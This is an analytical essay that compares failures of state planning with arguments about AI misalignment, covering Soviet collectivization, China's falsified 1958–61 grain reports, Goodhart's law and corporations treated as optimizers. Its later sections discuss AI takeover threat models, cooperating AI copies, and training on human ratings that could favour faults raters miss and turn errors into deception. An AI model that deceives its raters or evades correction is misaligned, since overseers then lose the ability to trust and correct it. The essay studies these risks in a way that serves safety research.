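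Two attempts at industrial farming illustrate the theory better. In 1918 Thomas Campbell founded a wheat farm of ninety-five thousand acres in Montana, saying that farming was about 90 percent engineering and only 10 percent agriculture. American and Soviet agronomists kept in touch and shared much of this faith. A drought and the end of a government price support soon ruined Campbell's company, and the financier J. P. Morgan lost $1 million. In the Soviet Union, the state forced peasants onto collective farms and millions starved. The two cases differ in too many ways, including scale, to count as an experiment. But Campbell had the simplification and the ideology without the coercive power, and his failure mostly hurt his investors.

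Of the four conditions, simplification has the most obvious counterpart in AI, in the data and scores that developers use for training. Ideology, which made the planners ambitious but also made them ignore bad news, is less essential to an AI. Horning quotes Scott's remark that the Tanzanian planners' picture of a modern village was almost impervious to disconfirming evidence. An AI that maximizes some quantity needs no ideology to be ambitious, and it has a reason to heed bad news, because false beliefs would lower its score. It would therefore be a more competent planner than the Tanzanian officials, though not necessarily a kinder one. If Farrell's comparison is right, some AI developers share the planners' faith, and they might ignore warnings about a system that was itself well informed.

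A bad objective does not give an AI coercive power. That power is an assumption of the fragility argument, which concerns a powerful optimizer. Most AI systems in use today have only the power that their owners give them. The weakness of civil society is a property of the people who would have to resist, not of the AI, and at present those people have courts, newspapers, elections and the ability to switch systems off. Those who expect a superintelligence to overcome all of these are in effect claiming that enough capability would produce both the coercive power and the weakness. They may be right, but Scott's cases are not evidence for it, because the states he studied found civil society already prostrate after a revolution or a colonial conquest.

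It is also unclear how reliable Scott's theory is. Alexander thought little was left of Scott's case once Scott conceded that planning had brought benefits such as better sanitation and enormous gains in farm productivity. Alexander also cited Japan's Meiji Restoration, a sudden and sweeping change that succeeded. But if Scott is even roughly right, people's ability to refuse a plan matters at least as much as the quality of its objective. That weakens the inference from "slightly wrong values" to disaster, but only for an AI that people can still refuse.

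### Detailed models and narrow objectives

State planners simplified partly because they could process so little information. Alexander quotes Scott's figures for the pint in eighteenth-century France, which was 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. No official in the capital could keep track of thousands of local customs. A trained model can handle much more variety. Developers can give it local measures, soil surveys, aerial photographs and letters of complaint without deciding in advance which few facts to keep.

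Scott distinguished *techne*, knowledge that people can write down as precise rules, from *metis*, practical skill that comes from long experience of similar but rarely identical tasks. He thought planners relied on *techne* and destroyed *metis*. Farrell thinks a large language model is neither. It simplifies the text it learns from, but it isn't anything like a rule. He leaves open whether machine learning can capture tacit knowledge better than the planners' formulas did.

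Horning is more doubtful. He expects people to develop new local knowledge around AI systems to make them seem to work, much as Soviet managers did around the plan. Some knowledge may also be missing from any training data, because a farmer who knows how one field behaves after rain may never have told anyone. More data also doesn't help if it comes from the wrong place. Alexander describes agricultural scientists in Tanzania whose crops sometimes did very well on a fenced experimental farm and then failed on every other farm.

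Even a model that learned all the local detail could be used to pursue a narrow objective. In the first chapter of his book, Scott says that simplification also depends on purpose. A forester has only a few objectives, so he has no interest in describing the forest's whole ecology. Suppose a forester in Saxony had a perfect model of his forest, including every fungus and every use that villagers made of elm bark. If he still ranked plans by timber volume, he would protect the fungi that feed the spruces and find out exactly who had been taking firewood. The detail would help him grow timber, but the villagers would lose the protection that his ignorance had given them.

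More accurate information about a population does not help it if the people who hold that information wish it harm. Alexander gives the example of the Netherlands during the Holocaust, where so few Jews survived partly because the country had a very accurate census of how many there were and where they lived. Some officials saved people by burning the records.

So a detailed model does not remove the danger of a narrow objective. Some of the simplification disappears, however, and only the rest moves into the training objective. Training usually requires a score, and a score is a single number, as the crown's revenue was. Revenue was a crude objective because nothing without a price could affect it. A reward model also produces one number, but rudeness, a false claim or a danger to a third party can all lower it, provided that the people whose judgements trained the model noticed such things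 and minded them. The simplification that remains is in the choice of whose judgements to collect, and about which cases.

The omissions that remain in a learned objective may be harder to find than those in the foresters' tables. Raghavan and Schneier argue that machines now produce legibility, and that the result can be legible to someone or something else but not to the person in charge. The foresters' tables were readable lists of trees by size and age, so a villager shown one could have pointed out that it had no column for fodder. The designers of a learned objective can test it on the cases they think of, but nobody can yet read through the network's weights and notice what is missing.

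## Planning agencies and corporations as weak optimizers

Agencies that set targets for a whole economy and large corporations both do things no single person could do. Some writers conclude that superhuman optimizers with questionable goals have existed for a long time. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in a BuzzFeed essay, comparing the imagined AI that pursues only paperclips with companies that pursue only money. Alexander disliked the essay but thought the comparison was good. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he grouped corporations and future superintelligences together as non-human optimizers, along with evolution, which optimizes for reproductive fitness.

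Corporations and planning agencies have pursued narrow goals for generations, and most of what people value has survived. If they are strong enough optimizers to test the fragility argument, this record is evidence against it. If they are too weak to test it, their failures can't support it much either.

### How strong was Gosplan?

The fullest published comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. He lists abilities that would make an AI dangerous and considers which of them corporations have. His examples are all companies, but the same tests apply to Gosplan, the Soviet Union's economic planning committee.

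Corporations do best at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But in 2010, a company of Microsoft's size could have done little better at Go than to let its strongest player choose the moves. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a large team of people who chose their moves together over the internet.

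Extra people help so little with strategy because the best plan improves slowly as the number of plans grows. Suppose each adviser proposes one plan, and the quality of plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten plans will average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Even these figures are optimistic, because advisers with the same training make the same mistakes and somebody still has to recognize the best plan. When the program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator took it for a mistake, and a committee of professionals would probably have voted it down.

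Gosplan could divide some of its work among clerks, who could collect figures from thousands of enterprises at the same time. Making the plan consistent was harder to divide, because each correction led to others. More steel required more coal, more coal required more railway wagons, and wagons required steel. This is presumably one reason the supply plan so often failed to match the production plan.

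Yudkowsky also considers efficiency. He calls a system epistemically efficient if nobody can systematically improve on its predictions, and instrumentally efficient if nobody can point out a better strategy for reaching its goals. He thinks corporations are neither. A company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, so outsiders could see the mistake when the board could not. Gosplan was probably further from efficiency than most companies. Managers hid what their factories could produce, so thousands of people knew better than Gosplan what it could ask of them.

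A corporation also can't do much to improve its own intelligence, because it consists almost entirely of human brains that it can't redesign. According to Arbital, companies that try something similar tend to get bogged down in internal regulations. Khrushchev's 1957 reorganization, which left some enterprises with contradictory orders, seems to fit this description. An AI, however, might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, and if each improvement made the next one easier, it could gain a long lead over its rivals.

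The last of these tests is speed. A large organization can do a lot of work in a day, but it can't react faster than the people in it. Gosplan worked in annual and five-year plans. Its slowness made the plans worse, but it also gave other people time to work around them. An AI that thought much faster than people do could act before anyone had time to respond.

By these tests, Gosplan was a weak optimizer with a lot of power. Its power came from a state that could reassign a factory's output or force peasants onto collective farms, and this did not improve the planners' choices. The fragility argument is about an agent that chooses extremely well. When Soviet plans failed because the planners had bad figures or could not reconcile them, the failures are evidence about incompetence.

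### Members who balk

Corporations are also limited by what their employees are willing to do, which has little to do with ability. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but that their employees would still balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. Smaller conflicts of interest restrain a company too. An executive may pass up a profit because he could go to prison for it. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who took the greatest risk would not receive all of the benefit.

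Gosplan's officials would presumably have balked at a plan that left Moscow without bread, since they and their families lived there. But an organization's members mostly balk at harm to people they care about or depend on. Tobacco executives did not balk at their customers' deaths. Soviet officials carried out collectivization while millions starved, and in China between 1958 and 1961 many officials passed on grain figures they had reason to doubt.

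This limit therefore did not prevent mass death, but it made the destruction of everything people value much less likely, because somebody inside the organization would have lost everything too. The fragility argument predicts an almost total loss, so this difference between organizations and AIs strengthens the argument, provided that the AI gives no weight to anyone's survival. An AI that had learned to care about people, even imperfectly, might refuse, as an official would.

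Even then, its objections might protect less reliably than those of a human staff. A ministry employs thousands of people with separate consciences, and a plan can fail because a few of them refuse to carry it out. Arbital describes an AI that runs as many perfectly cooperative copies of itself as its computers allow. If one copy would go along with a plan, the others probably would too.

Corporations also face resistance from outside. They need trading partners, compete with other companies, and operate under governments that can punish their directors. A state planner has fewer rivals at home. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most powerful human organizations should pose the largest risks, and that these are governments such as those of the United States and China. The history of planning seems to support this, since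 no company has a record comparable to Soviet collectivization.

### An argument that would also condemn corporations

The post was a reply to Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Grace summarizes the usual argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, partly because value is fragile. Third, these systems could take control of the future from humanity.

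Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. In this version, corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society would want. If a small error in an AI's values is fatal, a small error in a corporation's values should be too. Corporations can also do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and they seek power, so they should be expected to have destroyed humanity or taken control of it. Grace accepts that this version identifies real problems with corporations. But people do not generally think corporations will end human life, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

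An obvious reply is that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

This seems a fair demand, and Yudkowsky goes a long way towards meeting it on Arbital. The differences he lists include faster thinking, self-improvement, cooperative copies and a motive to kill all opposition. With these as premises, the argument no longer applies to corporations. But most of these differences describe what a paperclip maximizer could do, and some are true of it by definition. Anyone who applies the argument to real AI systems needs evidence that those systems will have these properties. The fragility of value isn't such evidence, because value is just as fragile when a corporation is in charge.

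Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that people would survive a superintelligence because they have survived corporations. Surviving one kind of explosion likewise does not show that all explosions are harmless.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to Grace's objections point by point, arguing that existing work had already dealt with some and that stating the argument slightly differently avoids the rest. They also thought that current alignment techniques would probably not be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. But Grace had asked for a restated argument, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the new premises are true.

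The argument can be restated to rely on continued progress. Perhaps an AI slightly more capable than a person would gain more by working within human institutions, as corporations do, than by trying to overthrow them. If AI keeps improving, some later system will be able to overpower today's institutions. But those institutions will change in the meantime. People will have more experience controlling AI, and they may have other AI systems to help them, so the capability needed for a takeover may rise too.

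Grace also doubts that human power comes mainly from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. If she is right, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would still be far weaker than a large organization. To outdo Gosplan, it would have to be equivalent to an organization. A very large number of copies of it might be, and they would not hide their capacity from one another as Soviet managers hid theirs from the planners.

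### When stronger selection helps

All of this assumes that a stronger optimizer with the same faulty objective does more harm. Often it does more good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the question with a very simple model,

*measure* = *goal* + *error*.

Suppose a ministry has to choose one of *n* factory designs. It can't observe a design's true value, the goal, so it picks the design with the highest score on a measure equal to true value plus an error. Let the true value and the error be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then, on average, half of a design's score is true value and half is error. The best-scoring of 10,000 designs has an expected score of about 5.4, so its expected true value is about 2.7, compared with 0 for a design picked at random.

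The error could instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also a symmetrical hump, but with extreme values so common that it has no average. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

| Number of designs | Expected value of the winner, normal error | Expected value of the winner, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |

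With normal errors, the ministry always gains by looking at more designs, although the gap between the winner's score and its true value keeps growing. This gap is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. With Cauchy errors, the ministry does fairly well with ten designs and gains almost nothing with 10,000. Among 10,000 designs, the one with the largest positive error wins, because the winning score is typically in the thousands while the best design's true value is about 4.

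El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for several distributions. When the error follows a power law, which is also heavy-tailed, and the goal has an upper limit, the expected goal first rises with stronger selection and then falls back to what a random choice would give. They call Goodhart's law strong when pushing the measure further harms the goal, and weak when pushing it further is useless. A high overall correlation between measure and goal gives little protection. Under their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting the top 49 percent of options, but not a smaller share. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

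If a few options are far better than the rest, and the measure's errors are less extreme than those differences, the measure also remains an excellent guide however hard one selects on it. A government choosing among possible vaccines may be in this position.

The fragility argument holds only if strong selection does worse than choosing at random, and it doesn't in any of these cases. To do worse, the measure has to be most wrong about the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors have heavier tails for worse options, the expected goal can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal. The railway junction described earlier is similar, since the agent's only mistake was to overvalue the crash. False reporting may have the same effect in a planned economy, because the official with the worst results has the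 most to hide and can write down any figure. A steel mill that games a target in tonnes can't inflate its results as freely, because there is a limit to how thick it can make the sheet.

It is unclear which case describes AI. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that errors become heavy-tailed when an algorithm changes the environment on which its designers tested it. They simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows him, and selected among 100,000 settings using a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the setting it ranked highest had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. A later section describes more direct evidence from experiments that optimize against real reward models.

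### Competition for resources

Stronger optimization can also do harm without any unlucky errors, if the things people value compete for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a world with several attributes that people value and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. Their main theorem has the following conditions:

- People always prefer more of every attribute, and the robot's objective always rewards more of each attribute it mentions.
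- Resources are limited, so that eventually the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or unacceptable to people. (The mathematical condition is that the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- Nobody changes the objective.

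Under these conditions, optimization eventually pushes human utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the designers chose and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The third condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. Intuitively, the robot gains a little of what its objective includes by giving up what the objective omits, and at some point the trade is no longer worthwhile for people. Soviet factories did much the same when they stopped making frying pans that were missing from the plan.

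The condition about low values is easy to overlook. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

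The website's owners would have done better to stop halfway, but they have lost only about 30 percent of the best possible utility. Pushing well-being below zero in this example would free no more resources, so the system would gain nothing by it. The loss can be unlimited only if the objective omits an attribute that can fall indefinitely and the system continues to gain as it falls. Human survival may be such an attribute for a machine that could use the land and energy people depend on, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer would. Whether it is depends on what the machine can do as well as on what its objective omits.

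Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this result. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, any gain on its objective is a real gain. This is hard in practice because designers would have to protect many things they have not listed. Alternatively, people can keep changing the objective so that it always mentions the attributes they currently care about most. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not interfere with their ability to change the objective.

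Soviet planners met some of these requirements. They revised the indicators, and factories changed the world slowly enough for the planners to see the results, though managers' false figures partly obscured them. The designers of a fast and capable AI might not get that chance. In this model, therefore, a stronger optimizer is more dangerous largely because it leaves less time for correction.

### What overfitting suggests about institutions

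Machine learning offers another reason to expect stronger optimization to produce worse results. A model trained too much on old examples can get worse at handling new ones, a problem called overfitting, and something similar may happen in institutions. A political system that becomes very efficient at rewarding popularity, for instance, may end up with leaders who are good at little else. On this view, becoming more efficient is itself dangerous when the target is only a proxy for the real goal. Some remedies also carry over. Engineers stop training early, and a government can similarly limit campaign spending or the time allowed for preparing a bid.

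But overfitting does not always get worse as models become more capable. Suppose someone fits a curve to ten data points. A curve with four adjustable numbers can't pass through all of them, but it follows the general trend. A curve with ten has just enough to pass through every point, but often only by swinging wildly between them. A curve with 10,000 has enough freedom to pass through all ten points and remain smooth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention a related pattern called double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise, and then fall again.

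The analogy therefore supports either conclusion, depending on where an institution or an AI lies on the curve, and nobody knows how to place Gosplan on it. It would be reckless to make an institution much better at pursuing a bad target in the hope of reaching the far side of the curve, since the curve for institutions may not have one. But "stronger, therefore worse" is not a general law, even in the field that inspired it. It needs a further premise about the tails of the error distribution or competition for resources.

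### How much an objective must specify

In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues give the most general version of the argument from strength. Their result applies to a fixed objective based only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. It does not cover objectives based directly on actions, as when an AI learns to imitate what people do.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there, leaving the world as it was. The other is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary objective, so it rearranges the world into something people would hardly recognize. Marklund and colleagues assume that the value of such a world is close to zero. An AI's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

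To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

(1/*p*) · [*V* log₂(*V*/*ε*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *ε*))]

bits of information about what the designers want. Here *ε* is roughly the value of the world that the superintelligent robot leaves behind. The other quantity, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. If outcomes are hard to attain, the designers need to specify many acceptable alternatives, and the requirement grows.

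Whether this is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With *V* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.001 and *p* = one in a million, the bracket is about 4 bits and the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This amounts to supposing that safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare.

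The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of another. Human values are not independent in this way, since someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer that they will dislike the next. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within known groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and the paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The result is best understood as a calculation of what follows if value is fragile. It cannot establish that fragility, because it assumes that pursuing an arbitrary objective leaves almost nothing of worth.

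Their result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that under a mild condition a suitably limited agent can still do some good, however little information the designers provide. But it doesn't include a method for finding the right limit. Developers try to approximate that limit by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. Gosplan may have stayed in the useful range simply because it could not optimize any harder.

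### Do capable systems fail coherently?

A strong optimizer is dangerous in these models because it consistently pursues the same wrong objective. Corporations don't, as Yudkowsky points out, because their members want different things. Grace doubts that AI systems will necessarily be much more consistent. An AI might run a supermarket chain at a profit as a competent manager does, without seeking strange new ways to make money or trying to control everything that affects profit. If extreme maximizers tend to have harmful side effects, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the firm's success in unforeseen ways.

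Grace also questions whether an inconsistent AI would correct itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it wavers between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't claim to know.

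*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) treats this as an empirical question. Its starting point is the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 and which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. The paper divides a model's error into two parts:

*error* = *bias*² + *variance*.

A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question shows bias, and one that switches among the answers shows variance. Failures that are mostly bias look like the pursuit of a wrong objective, while failures that are mostly variance look more like industrial accidents. The Soviet record includes both. A mill that made its sheet too heavy year after year was biased, but enterprises that received conflicting orders from several departments suffered from something closer to variance.

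The paper measures incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. In one artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as the models grew larger. If powerful AI systems in general failed this way, the fragility argument would be somewhat weaker. Such systems would err in a different direction each time, so they would not keep steering the world towards the same bad outcome or work against people repairing the damage.

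But we cannot infer from a larger share of variance whether bias has become more or less dangerous. Suppose a model has 4 units of error from bias and 4 from variance, while a larger model has 1 from bias and 3 from variance. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 50 to 75 percent even though both kinds of error fall. The larger model still has a consistent bias, and if it also has far more influence over the world, that smaller bias could do more harm than the original one. An accident caused by variance can also be irreversible if the system controls something important enough.

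Developers today usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so it is not explicitly optimizing anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether such a model would still behave as if it were pursuing a fixed objective.

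## China's grain reports, 1958 to 1961: correction when reports are false

A bad plan does limited harm if somebody notices the damage in time and has the power to stop it. During China's Great Leap Forward, this kind of correction failed for more than two years, and millions of people starved while the government exported grain. Alignment writers do not seem to have used this famine as an example in any detail, so comparing it with AI tests their argument on a new case.

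This case also tests the hope, raised in the previous section, that an AI that had learned to care about people would refuse to harm them. The planners and officials of the Great Leap knew that hunger was bad.

### The harvest of 1958

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake British industry in fifteen years. The government merged farms into huge communes, which it expected to grow much more grain with fewer workers, and moved millions of peasants into industry. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had wanted a slower pace, and Mao forced them to confess this as a mistake. Some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, and enthusiasts won promotion.

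Local officials then competed to report record harvests, known as "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. The national average grain yield the year before had been about 1.5 tonnes per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that reported their 1958 output to the central government. All of them exaggerated, by anywhere from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

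*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) traces how the official figure for that harvest changed. The table adds two other estimates. Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, gave one to Mao after allowing for local exaggeration. The other, by foreign researchers, comes from *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in China* (1962).

| Figure for grain output in 1958 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
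| Forecast based on local claims | 525 |
| Tan's estimate, November 1958 | 425, and at worst 375 |
| First official figure | 375 |
| Official revision, August 1959 | 250 |
| Foreign estimate, 1962 | 210 |
| Official revision, 1979 | 200 |

The harvest had barely grown from 195 million tonnes in 1957. An and colleagues suspect that even the 200 million figure is partly a guess.

The government acted on the claims. It worried about where to store all the grain, and by 1959 it had cut the area sown with grain by 13 percent. Output fell by 15 percent in 1959 and by another 16 percent in 1960. But procurement, the grain that the state took from the countryside, rose from 46 million tonnes in 1957 to 64 million in 1959. Net exports that year reached a record 4.2 million tonnes. The grain left in rural areas fell from 273 kilograms per person to 193.

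In Guangshan county, Henan, officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tonnes when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tonnes, under a third of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one. When peasants handed over only 62,500 tonnes, the officials began a brutal campaign against people they accused of hiding grain.

Hunger then reduced the next harvest, because starving peasants were too weak to plant and reap. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61 percent of the fall in output to excessive procurement and the diversion of labour and land from farming. Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

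### Information, concern and freedom to speak

Local officials knew what was happening. They lived beside the people who were starving, and some carried out the grain seizures. Statisticians also knew that the figures were false. Xue Muqiao, who had directed the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later.

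They had good reason to be afraid. The government began to moderate its policies early in 1959. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the Great Leap and the false reports, though his letter did not mention famine. Mao dismissed him and renewed the campaign. In August the government cut its figure for the 1958 harvest by a third, yet it took more grain from the countryside in 1959 than in 1958. A few officials reported shortages in 1959, but the central government told them to find their own solutions. Some months later they announced that the problem was under control, although the famine had become worse.

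It is harder to establish what the leaders in Beijing knew. They had banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage. Newspapers reported triumphs, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Fan and colleagues try to infer what each side knew from how grain moved. The central government decided how much grain each province sent away, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to the villages, which Beijing largely could not observe. By 1959 or even earlier, provincial officials were selling back more grain where the famine was worse. The central government did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and that Beijing was largely unaware of it.

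This assumes that Beijing would have sent relief if it had known. The same pattern would appear if the leaders had known but not cared enough. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely because peasants were the party's main supporters, because famines had helped bring down several dynasties, and because Mao eventually reversed most of the policies. But some historians who have used Chinese archives believe the failure was evident early and that leaders deliberately ignored it.

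Mao could have reversed course without being concerned about the victims. An and colleagues built a model of a planner who cares only about present and future industrial output, and who values peasants' food only because it keeps them strong enough to work. In one simulation, the planner believes that collective farming has raised productivity by 40 percent, when it has actually lowered it by 5 percent. He takes too much grain and too many workers from the farms, and the harvest collapses. He changes course as soon as he learns the truth, because he can't build up industry with starving farmers. If he learns it a year later, the collapse is deeper and lasts longer.

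False reports may not fully explain the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent mass death. The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the food was distributed. The state fixed each region's procurement in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. For example, to leave 250 kilograms per person in two regions expected to harvest 400 and 300, the state would demand 150 from the first and 50 from the second. If both harvests then fell by a fifth, the more productive region would be left with 170 kilograms per person and the other with 190. Actual death rates were higher in the more productive regions. Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexible system explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

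On their account, honest reports might have arrived too late to change the quotas. Fan and colleagues object that the system had adjusted before. After floods in 1954, the state cut procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent grain into the province. Procurement failed to track the harvest only in 1959 and 1960, when Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were. Both explanations may be partly right, since a slow system does more damage when its information is also false.

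Human values did give some protection. Many provincial officials returned grain to the villages when they could do so without telling Beijing, but they helped much less when helping meant contradicting Mao. The famine is therefore strong evidence that sharing human values is not enough to prevent a disaster. It is weaker evidence for the fragility argument, which concerns an agent with the wrong values, because a ruler or an AI with excellent values could also cause a famine by acting on false reports and punishing the people who corrected them.

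### How the news reached Beijing

China's leaders learned the truth by bypassing the officials who normally reported to them. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders hid the deaths and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of the deaths only on 24 October 1960. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961 and discovered how far officials had exaggerated the harvests.

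Meng and colleagues date the first systematic response to the summer of 1960, but large-scale relief came only in 1961. The government lowered procurement, sent workers back to their villages and let households store and cook their own food. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million, even though the countryside had less grain per person than the year before. State granaries had held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, so earlier relief could have saved many people. Grain output did not pass its 1957 level until 1966.

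### The executive who paid for fewer error messages

Engineers usually make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth thinks that humanity will probably survive if this approach works for AI, so he concentrates on how it could fail. He imagines a software executive who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently instead of reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, and probably more over time, but the executive sees fewer of them.

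Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it towards the ratings, has the same effect. The training corrects some faults, but a fault that raters overlook doesn't lower the model's rating, so training also favours the kinds of fault that people tend to miss. This doesn't require cunning from the model, and Wentworth expects it even at low levels of capability. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* applies the same reasoning to misrepresentation. Because raters penalize only the cases they catch and reward the rest, training could gradually turn accidental errors into sophisticated deception. One proposed remedy is to have people score a fixed set of described outcomes that the model has had no chance to tailor to them.

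The grain reports fit Wentworth's pattern well, because Mao rewarded good news and officials who sent bad news lost out to those who did not. But Xue's statisticians could privately keep accurate figures. If AI training favours a fault that no rater can recognize, there may be no accurate record of it anywhere.

Wentworth considers the objection that real organizations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still alive. He replies that humanity survived only because twentieth-century human capabilities could hardly wipe out the species. Limited capability was surely one reason, since nobody in Beijing could have starved the whole world, but he leaves out that organizations also sometimes find their hidden problems. In 1961 the Chinese state still had the power to go on taking grain, and many more people would have died if it had. It stopped because the news finally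 reached leaders who had reasons to act on it.

One commenter on the essay accused Wentworth of a false dichotomy between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. Training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and might do enough good to change the outcome. Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can recognize 80 of them. If training removes only those 80, the model is much better, but the same raters will find nothing wrong with it. Its safety depends on how serious the remaining 20 are.

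Wentworth answered that companies will anyway remove the faults their customers notice, so extra research on the method helps only if ordinary commercial effort falls just short. He thinks that very unlikely, but the commenter saw no reason to treat that case as negligible. Wentworth was also nearly certain that iteration fails. His examples don't support that much confidence, because they show how a correction loop can break but not how often this happens.

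Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that iteration would probably fail, but disagrees that anyone can know this in advance. He imagines an AI called Yunna, roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people who think fast and work together. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction and shutdown, and a large, suspicious staff watches it. Thinking aloud, Harms guesses that a sudden jump in capability has a 25 percent chance of causing disaster, deception 50 percent, and the developers' confusion about what they are aiming for 70 percent. If these dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

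Wentworth objected that training selects for what a model produces, not for the thinking behind it. A model rewarded for searching its own mind for schemes might learn to produce text that only looks like such a search. Harms compared the developers to a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands algebra. The teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this approach mostly fails in practice because people measure something easy and misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, so they would do better to ignore the measurement.

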